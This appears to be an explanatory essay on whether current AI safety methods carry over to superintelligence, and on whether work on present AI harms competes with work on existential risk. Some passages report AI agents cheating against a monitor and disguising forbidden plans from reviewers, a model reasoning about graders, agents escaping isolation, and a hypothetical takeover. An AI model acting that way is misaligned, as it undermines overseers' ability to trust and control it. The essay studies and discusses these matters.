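Yudkowsky and Soares think one failure cannot appear early. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to their book, argues that an AI too weak to take over sees no realistic option of doing so, and therefore cannot show what it would do if it had one. They compare this to testing whether a colleague, Bob, would be a safe national dictator by making him mock dictator of his town. If Bob behaves well while the townspeople can still throw him out, that reveals little about what he would do with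 an army.

Researchers could try to trick a weaker system into believing that it has a chance to take over. According to the supplement, a system that falls for the trick is less capable than the one that matters. A system that is told it has a weapon is also in a different position from one that has built a weapon and understands it in detail. Alternatively, researchers could try to read the system's internal activity and predict what it would do if the opportunity were real. That prediction would depend on a theory of how AI systems think, and nobody could fully test the theory on a superintelligence beforehand.

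This argument shows that some uncertainty will remain, but not how much. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Newtonian mechanics, which made very accurate predictions for centuries but fails near the speed of light. Small anomalies, such as one in Mercury's orbit, were the only warnings. But engineers also relied on Newtonian mechanics to send the first spacecraft to Mars, so a well-tested theory can work for something nobody has tried before. The trial in Bob's town would also be informative, because if he abused even mock power, nobody should give him real power. Bad behaviour in a weak system is therefore strong evidence, much stronger than good behaviour would be.

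A commenter on *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* objects that pessimists need a further reason to expect that a method that aligns a system just short of superintelligence would fail on superintelligence itself. If capability rises in small steps, each system differs only slightly from the last. Pessimists can answer that a small step in capability may greatly change a system's options, as when it first becomes able to defeat its overseers. The dispute is partly about whether a system's goals and behaviour would stay the same when its options change.

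### Learning from crashes

In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) uses aviation to answer the objection that present fixes cannot scale to superintelligence. Early aircraft inspections developed into today's strict airworthiness rules over decades of learning from failures, and she expects AI standards to develop in a similar way. She notes that aviation, nuclear power, pharmaceuticals and cybersecurity share some principles, including backup systems, continuous monitoring, and standards that change as evidence accumulates, all of which AI developers could adopt.

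Much AI safety research is already practical in this way. Kasirzadeh and a colleague reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers published by November 2023. About two-thirds proposed or tested a concrete way to reduce a risk, and very few dealt explicitly with extinction. The review does not show whether these methods will carry over to more advanced systems, and Kasirzadeh concedes that AI presents fundamentally different challenges.

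Aviation could learn from its failures because, after each crash, investigators were still there to study the wreckage and engineers could change the next aircraft. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* describes projects that had no such opportunity. NASA built its Viking 1 Mars lander to accept software updates from Earth so that engineers could fix problems after launch. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery, but it accidentally overwrote the antenna-pointing software, and they never regained contact. The people in charge of an advanced AI system would similarly depend on methods for retraining it or shutting it down, which could fail too.

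NASA lost another probe, Mars Observer, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best explanation is that fuel vapour leaked past a valve and built up during eleven months in zero gravity, conditions that engineers could not fully reproduce on Earth. According to the essay, experience with earlier probes still got Mars Observer most of the way, so practice did carry over, but not quite enough for the mission to succeed.

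Past experience can also mislead. After the First World War, France built a line of forts suited to that war, and left a gap at the Ardennes because it expected the forest to slow an invader. Germany attacked through the Ardennes in 1940. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by deploying an advanced system more confidently because a method had worked on every earlier model.

Analogies like these can support either side. *What misalignment looks like as capabilities scale* suggests that the most valuable research will reason in detail about how methods would work on much stronger systems, rather than mainly solve early versions of the problems in existing ones. A participant in the discussion doubted that developers would build the more ambitious supervision methods, since few leading systems at the time used RLHF. RLHF later became standard, so a method can spread quickly once it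 helps companies sell a product, but methods that help only with future systems don't have this advantage.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

RLHF works well when people can tell whether an answer is good. They could not do this reliably if a system wrote a million lines of code that nobody understood. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, used existing models to study this problem. A small model stood in for the human supervisors and a large one for a superhuman system.

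They first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. They then trained the large model, the "student", on those imperfect labels. Finally, they trained the large model separately on correct labels to find its "ceiling", or how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their main measure was the *performance gap recovered*:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

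If the supervisor gets 60% of the answers right, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, the result is

(72 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.6

The student has recovered 60% of the gap, a score of 0.6. A score of 0 would mean that it did no better than its supervisor, and a score of 1 would mean that the supervisor's mistakes had not hurt its performance.

A student model can outperform its supervisor because it already learned a great deal in pre-training, so the supervisor's labels may only need to indicate the task. But the student can also learn to copy the supervisor's errors, and the results differed greatly between tasks.

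| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | With improved methods |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | About half, with GPT-4 as the student and a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 | Nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest supervisors, over 40% in some cases where the models were closer in size | Better when the training went through models of intermediate size |
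| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10% | 30–40%, but only by using correct answers to decide when to stop training |

The improvement on language questions came from rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. This made it copy fewer of the supervisor's mistakes.

These results date from 2023, and OpenAI's models have changed a great deal since then. The worst result was on predicting people's preferences, the task that RLHF depends on. The chess result gives some support to the idea of aligning systems in small steps, with each model supervising a slightly stronger one. But the same approach improved results only slightly on language questions and not at all on predicting preferences.

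A student with a high score can still make many errors. Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling model is right 99% of the time. A student that recovers 80% of the gap is right 91.2% of the time, so it makes almost nine times as many mistakes as the ceiling model. That error rate may be acceptable in a chess program, but not in a monitor that has to detect sabotage.

Burns and colleagues pointed out two ways in which their experiment was probably too easy. First, future models will have learned from vast amounts of human writing and will be good at predicting human judgements, including mistaken ones. The students in the experiment had no comparable training in imitating small models, and the larger students copied fewer errors. Second, the students had probably seen human answers to similar questions in pre-training, whereas superhuman knowledge might not appear in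 any text. In one test of this concern, an old image-recognition model supervised a stronger one that had never seen labelled images, and the student still did much better than its supervisor.

People also could not use the formula to confirm success on a truly superhuman task, because calculating the ceiling requires correct answers that they would not have. The experiment is useful for comparing methods on tasks that people can check, but they would have to apply a method to superhuman tasks without a score.

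A later theoretical paper, *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), derives upper and lower bounds on the student's errors in classification tasks, and finds that this approach is limited mainly by the weak supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor needs to do well on new examples and be well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. The student should not train on the supervisor's labels for too long, or it will learn the errors in them. If people are the supervisors, they need to know when their own judgments are unreliable, which could be hard with a system that is good at persuasion.

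### AI systems that do alignment research

If present models can do alignment research, people may not have to devise every method for supervising advanced systems themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether models could do this research on ten known failures, including deception, giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs, and complying with disguised harmful requests.

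For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair a small open-weight model. Each agent read about earlier methods and the other agents' results, and wrote a short paper describing its proposal. It then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single chip and received a score. The agents could repeat this for up to 48 hours.

The score was based on three to five benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed, then took the geometric mean. If a method closed 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps, its score would be

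(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.4

The ordinary average would be about 0.57. The geometric mean gives a lower score to a method that does well on some tests but poorly on another, which discourages agents from training for one test. Chen and colleagues also hid another benchmark from the agents, stopped them from copying a stronger model's answers, and rejected methods that clearly damaged the target's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

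For each of the ten failures, the agents' highest-scoring method raised the hidden benchmark score above the untrained model's. Methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as those the agents had used to develop them. This is direct evidence of carry-over, although the larger models were still far from the frontier. When the agents optimised for only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so work on a narrow test may reveal little about the wider problem.

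For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favoured the agents. The researchers could not see their results and try again, whereas the agents' figure was the best of about 150 attempts, which inflates it. In a separate comparison, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own.

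A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, but in some it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. The monitor might miss more cheating by an agent that tried harder to evade it.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, its best attempt used roughly 2,400 examples and scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the released model. This resembles the weak-to-strong experiment, but the two models were only two points apart (156 and 158) on a broad index of capability. Sonnet 5 also optimised for the same auditing tool that produced the final score, and the result covers the ten failures rather than alignment in general.

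Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This gap matters because OpenAI's o3 came to reason more about graders and monitors during that kind of training. Agents also can't optimise against a failure that nobody has discovered. Some failures may appear only when a model works for days, so each attempt to fix them would take much longer than 30 minutes.

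The other difficulty is checking the agents' work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers research that looks convincing but contains a serious mistake, rather than deliberate sabotage or a failure to find any solution. Many tasks in alignment research have no clear right answer, so people and other agents may both miss such mistakes. Developers would then wrongly believe that the next system was aligned, whereas they would know if the agents had found no solution. Chen and colleagues largely avoided this danger by choosing problems with existing benchmarks, so their success does not show how agents would do on problems without benchmarks.

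### Benchmarks that mostly measure capability

Safety benchmarks can give a false impression of progress. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared results on safety benchmarks with general capabilities across dozens of models. Many of the safety scores correlated strongly with capability and training compute. A company could therefore present a more capable model's higher safety score as progress in safety, even if only its general capabilities had improved.

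Suppose a new model scores 70 on a safety benchmark where its predecessor scored 50. If other models of similar capability typically score 68, safety work probably accounts for only about two of the 20 points. The model may still be safer in that respect, because understanding a request better can prevent mistakes. But researchers would learn little about how to make an advanced system safe, since most of the improvement would have happened without their work. Safety research is more likely to contribute when it addresses problems that greater capability does not solve or makes worse.

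The comparison dates from 2024, so its correlations may not hold for newer models and benchmarks. Chen and colleagues avoided much of the problem by comparing each model with itself before and after a short period of training, so greater size could not explain the improvement. However, they checked only for losses of capability, so some of the improvement could still have come from an increase in capability.

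### What each kind of work depends on

Some kinds of safety research depend on present technology much more than others do.

| Kind of work | What carry-over depends on | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating systems and limiting their access | The system cannot get past the barriers | Agents escaped in 2026, and developers repaired the barriers |
| Training against known failures | The failures appear in weaker models, and benchmarks measure them properly | Agents reduced ten failures, mostly in small models |
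| Supervising strong models with weaker ones | The gap is small, or the stronger model does not copy its supervisor's errors | Good results on language questions, poor ones on human preferences |
| Reading a model's internal activity | Later systems represent things in similar ways, or theory predicts how they will change | Probes can distinguish test prompts from real ones, but not reliably |
| Automating alignment research | People can recognise a bad result | Success where benchmarks already exist |
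| Theory about systems that outthink people | The reasoning is right without a full test | Some of the feared failures have since appeared |

Training against known failures will probably carry over to the next few generations of models, which seem likely to use similar technology. Isolating a model depends less on how it works, but the barriers must withstand a system that may be better than their designers at finding flaws. Theory is the least tied to present technology but also the hardest to check, so abandoning experiments in favour of theory would be unwise.

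Present research could also help indirectly, by making the next models trustworthy enough to do alignment research. Those models might find methods suited to their successors, even if today's methods stop working. This would require a series of handovers from each generation of models to the next, and every one would have to succeed. If each handover had a 95% chance of preserving alignment and nobody repaired the failures, the chance that ten handovers would all succeed would be about 60% (0.95^10). Careful checking could improve those odds, but the later handovers would be the hardest to check.

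## Whether work on present harms and work on existential risk compete

Money spent on making advanced systems safe could instead go to harms that AI already causes, such as biased hiring decisions, fraud and fake sexual images. Researchers who study present harms and researchers who study existential risk have long accused each other of getting in the way. The accusation usually mixes three claims:

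- Attention: worrying about one danger makes the public worry less about the other.
- Resources: the two kinds of work compete for money, experts and legislators' time.
- Measures: rules that reduce one danger do nothing about the other.

Any of these could be true without the others. Voters might worry about both present harms and existential risk while their parliament has time for only one bill. If that bill reduced both, the shortage of time would matter much less.

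### The case against prioritising extinction

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research group, published a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, reply that governments pass only so many laws a year and academics can study only so many problems. Societies spend little on deflecting asteroids, although one could destroy humanity, because other problems are more pressing. Richards and colleagues think research on extinction should continue but rank below work on surveillance, manipulation and lost jobs.

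They also expect plenty of warning. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and data centres, so a superintelligence would have a reason to keep humanity alive until machines ran the whole supply chain. People would see that automation coming and could intervene. But this dependence gives a system no reason to leave people in charge, and a permanent loss of control would also be an existential catastrophe.

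Richards and colleagues claim that prioritising existential risk may hinder work on known harms, but not the reverse. Limited time alone can't explain this asymmetry, because an hour spent on either problem is an hour not spent on the other. They also need the premise, which they defend, that solving present problems blocks many of the routes to extinction. For example, teaching people to resist manipulation by today's chatbots might help them resist a cleverer system.

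AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates the effects of automated systems, objects mainly to longtermism, which *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) defines as the idea that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. A measure that lowers the probability of extinction by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average if we count only the 8 billion people alive today. If we also count 10^16 people who might live in the future, it would save 10 billion. That is more than everyone now alive, so no measure that helps only present people could match it.

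Loi and colleagues reply that the probabilities in such calculations are personal guesses about something unprecedented, and that human rights and dignity can't be included in them. They also accuse longtermists of treating superintelligence as inevitable, which replaces the question of whether to build it with the question of how to align it. And they think distant risks suit AI companies, because those risks don't threaten current profits.

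Their objection works well against tiny probabilities multiplied by enormous populations, but many people who fear extinction don't reason that way. For someone who sees a 5% chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade, the expected loss is 400 million people alive today. The dispute is then about whether the 5% estimate is right, and it is still a guess. The point about profits has weakened since 2025, because fears about advanced capabilities led OpenAI to pause training and delay products.

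### The opposite complaint

Some people who worry about existential risk think present harms get too much attention, or at least are less serious. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) cites a 2023 interview in which the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton distinguished his fears from those of Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI ethics researcher, which he said were not "existentially serious".

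*Big bang, low bar* discusses critics who would set existential risk aside, including the editors of *Nature*, who in 2023 urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. A committee of Britain's House of Lords likewise said that exaggerated apocalyptic fears must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. But the committee also accepted that catastrophic risks could not be ruled out and noted the lack of early-warning indicators. Without such indicators, a government that waits to address these risks until they look pressing may start too late.

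*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that neither side's list describes the harms facing poorer countries very well. Kenya, for instance, had organised misinformation campaigns before today's language models existed. So somebody has to decide whose harms count as "present harms".

### Attempts at reconciliation

The researcher Seth Baum called the two groups "presentists" and "futurists". *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) summarizes his distinction: presentists want attention to go to existing and near-term AI, and futurists want it to go to AI that could transform the world. The names made it clear that the groups disagreed about priorities and did not simply specialize in different subjects. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who proposed ways to bridge the divide in 2019, pointed out that the players and parameters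 are fairly clear for immediate problems but not for longer-term ones.

Prunkl and Whittlestone think the labels "near-term" and "long-term" cause some of the quarrel, because they combine four separate choices:

- Capabilities: whether to study present systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether to study immediate effects or effects far in the future.
- Certainty: whether to study well-understood problems or speculative ones.
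- Extremity: whether to study harms of every size or concentrate on the largest.

A researcher's answers to these can differ. Someone might ask how today's products, which need large amounts of data, will change people's expectations of privacy over several decades. That question combines present capabilities with distant impacts. Such questions fit neither of the old labels, and researchers neglected them.

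The labels "near-term" and "long-term" also caused misunderstandings. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not assume it would come soon. By late 2026 the labels fit even less well, because the "long-term" danger might come first. If the AI Futures Project is right, systems better than top experts could arrive before December 2027, when the EU's "near-term" rules on hiring software are due to apply.

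*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) adds a procedure for setting priorities, borrowed from corporate risk management. A manager places each risk on a grid by its likelihood and impact, then chooses whether to tolerate it, reduce it, pass it to someone else or end the activity that causes it. As a tentative example, Sætra and Danaher put human extinction at low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination at very high likelihood and lower impact. A chemical company manages risks this way when it works to prevent spills next month while planning for a future in which its whole business model may fail.

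A company's board can settle such priorities, but society has no equivalent body. Sætra and Danaher recognise that some critics would refuse to fill in the grid because they see the choice of which risks to quantify as political. The linguist Emily Bender has said that people focused on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms. In that case, Sætra and Danaher see a slim chance of a limited deal on policies both groups already want, such as audits of algorithms and bans on military uses of AI.

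Experts may be less divided than the best-known participants in this debate. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts chose the three of 24 risks that worried them most for 2025–2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), centralisation of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Each risk would have got 12.5% if everyone had chosen at random, so even the most common choice was far from a consensus. All three risks already cause some harm and could also contribute to a catastrophe.

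### What people worry about after reading about extinction

The attention claim is the easiest to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three survey experiments that tested it with 10,800 people. The researchers recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice, and the researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

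Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers. Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be.

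Reading about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. It did not consistently make them less concerned about immediate harms, and in February it raised their rating of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. Throughout, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

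One result, from May, did suggest a distraction effect. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference just missed statistical significance after adjustment for multiple tests. The larger June experiment did not reproduce this and found a rise of 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. The June figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A small distraction effect is therefore still possible, but a large one is unlikely, at least after a single set of headlines.

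Years of news coverage might affect people differently than five headlines. Participants could also rate every risk as worrying, whereas a legislature or a foundation has to choose among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts the result as evidence about individuals but not about institutional agendas, funding, expertise or regulators' attention.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. A post on the forum LessWrong, *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, goes further and treats the experiments as showing that the claim about distraction is untrue, though they show this only for what individual people say in a survey.

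People who want to prevent extinction may even gain from talking about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. They tested messages on 1,063 people. Several of the researchers work for advocacy groups, so they have a stake in finding messages that work, but also a good reason to want an accurate answer.

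### Money, experts and legislators' time

Nobody seems to have tested the resources claim as carefully. Loi and colleagues, citing a 2023 post on LessWrong, point out that Open Philanthropy, a large American funder, gave $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. Even if the figure is accurate, it does not show that research on present harms lost anything, because the funder might otherwise have spent the money on something unrelated to AI.

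Loi and colleagues also describe a fellowship through which Open Philanthropy placed a technology specialist in the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the Senate's work on AI policy. That is real influence, but to establish competition they would need to show that the senator gave up some other work as a result.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms into causal steps and questions each one. Critics often say, for example, that talk of extinction creates hype, which attracts investment and distracts from harm. But the release of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear of extinction. Even if talk of extinction did increase investment, critics would still have to show that the added investment reduced work on present harms.

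Delaying rules on present harms while rules on future ones go ahead doesn't by itself show that the two compete. In summer 2026 the EU postponed its rules on high-risk uses just as it began to enforce its rules on the most capable models. The main reason for the delay was that technical standards were unfinished, and the same amendment added two bans aimed at present harms.

Work on present harms and work on existential risk most plausibly compete for resources that are scarce and slow to increase. Experienced AI auditors already seem scarce, and although a government can raise a budget in a year, it can't train more of them that quickly. An auditor who spends a month checking a company's defences against loss of control can't spend that month checking hiring software.

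### When present harms lead to catastrophe

According to two theories, present harms and existential risk are not separate problems. Kasirzadeh distinguishes *decisive* existential risk, in which one abrupt event destroys humanity or its prospects, from *accumulative* existential risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from.

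Her example is a fictional 2040 in which manipulation, insecurity, mass surveillance, economic instability and rights violations have already done great damage. An AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, and people who no longer trust any source of information can't agree on a response. Regional conflicts then grow into larger wars, though each of these problems would have been survivable alone.

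*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) makes the related point that AI can increase dangers it did not create. Suppose that a crisis capable of destroying civilisation, such as a severe pandemic, has a 1% chance of occurring each year, and that society would fail to recover in 2% of cases. The annual existential risk is 0.02%. If disinformation makes cooperation harder and raises the 2% to 4%, the annual risk doubles to 0.04%, even though AI did not cause the crisis.

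One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 spread and disrupted economies. The pandemic is evidence that a crisis can become global, but not that the damage would be permanent, since the world recovered from the worst of it. Her theory also needs a way to tell when accumulated damage is becoming critical, which she acknowledges nobody has yet developed.

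Gradual disempowerment is a different route to catastrophe, which would not require a collapse. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need them. American workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did nearly all of this work better and more cheaply, companies and states would have much less reason to consider what people want.

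The usual remedies could make people dependent in a new way. If a state taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, citizens would rely on the state for money, and it would no longer need their taxes. They might still vote, but they would have little leverage over a government that ignored the result. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its user asked.

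Present harms are therefore less central to gradual disempowerment than to Kasirzadeh's theory. The incentive to replace people is the main thing that carries over from the present. Removing bias from a hiring program protects applicants, but if the program also works better, companies may hand over hiring decisions sooner. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track how many important decisions AI makes, require human oversight for some of them and tax AI revenue to support human participation. They regard limits on AI's influence mostly as stopgaps, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment.

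Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both theories for treating society as too passive. In his view, they include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the process, such as protest, political conflict and changes of opinion. This is a good reason to doubt that society would slide smoothly into catastrophe. The criticism is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice and resist, and answer that resistance may fail because companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture. Public reactions also wouldn't guarantee a good outcome, because fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious conflict.

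### Five measures

Whether measures for one danger help with the other depends on the measure and on which route to catastrophe one has in mind.

| Measure | Present harms | Sudden catastrophe | Accumulating harm or gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias testing | Strong | Very little | Protects rights and trust, but does not stop AI from replacing people |
| Incident reporting | Strong if the law covers ordinary harms | Useful if near misses count and there is time to respond | Useful if someone looks for patterns across industries |
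| Whistleblower protection | Strong if it covers ordinary harms | Strong | Can expose hidden harms, but not a change that happens openly |
| Model security | Limited | Strong against theft, some help against escape | Reduces attacks on vital services |
| Compute limits | Very little | Strong while advanced systems need large training runs | Slow the process, but existing systems stay in use |

Bias testing compares how a system treats different groups. If a hiring program recommends 30% of men and 15% of equally qualified women, the employer has a problem to fix, whatever the cause. But a model that treats every group equally could still break out of a test environment. Some research methods are useful for both kinds of work. Kasirzadeh gives the example of interpretability, which began as an effort to make models' decisions explainable for social reasons and is now also used in research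 on existential risk.

Incident reporting can serve work on both present harms and existential risk, because investigators use similar skills to find out why a chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and why an agent attacked another company. Its limits come mostly from how laws define an incident. California's SB 53, which did not clearly cover even the attack on Hugging Face, does not require a company to report that a model discriminated against thousands of applicants. A broader law could cover both kinds of incident, with separate categories so that urgent warnings aren't missed among routine complaints.

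Whistleblower protection has the widest use because an employee may discover any kind of danger. Extending SB 53's special protection to reports of serious ordinary harms would not weaken it for the employees it already covers.

Model security keeps criminals and foreign states from stealing a model's weights. This matters a great deal if the model can help someone build a weapon. It does less to prevent fraud or fake images, because people can use models whose weights are already public for both. Good isolation can also help keep a misaligned agent inside the developer's network. However, Richards and colleagues warn that restricting the release of models and training data could make AI less transparent and strengthen monopolies. Security against theft doesn't require such restrictions, but a policy that forbids developers to publish their weights does have these drawbacks.

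Compute limits are the most specialised of the five. The MIRI draft would stop the largest training runs but allow people to keep using existing systems, including those that discriminate or spread false information. The limits might slow the growth in energy use and give workers more time to adjust. They would also require a powerful inspectorate, which people worried about surveillance and concentrated power have reason to fear.

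Kasirzadeh suggests that decisive risks need central control, somewhat like nuclear non-proliferation, while accumulative risks need many specialised bodies that share what they find. Compute limits fit the first approach and bias testing fits the second. A government can pursue both, but each needs its own staff.

### Which claims hold up

Of the three claims, the one about public attention is most clearly contradicted by the evidence. The claim about measures is roughly true of bias testing and compute limits, but false of incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Competition for resources, especially experts, remains plausible, but those who argue for it have shown only that existential risk attracts money and influence, not that work on present harms gets less as a result. Researchers could test this by comparing grants, staffing and legislative calendars before and after existential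 risk became prominent in 2023.

How much the two kinds of work compete also depends on how legislators write the rules. If a law covers only catastrophic dangers, people worried about ordinary harms must campaign for a separate one. A single law with definitions broad enough to cover both would need only one campaign and one reporting office, though that office would need more staff.
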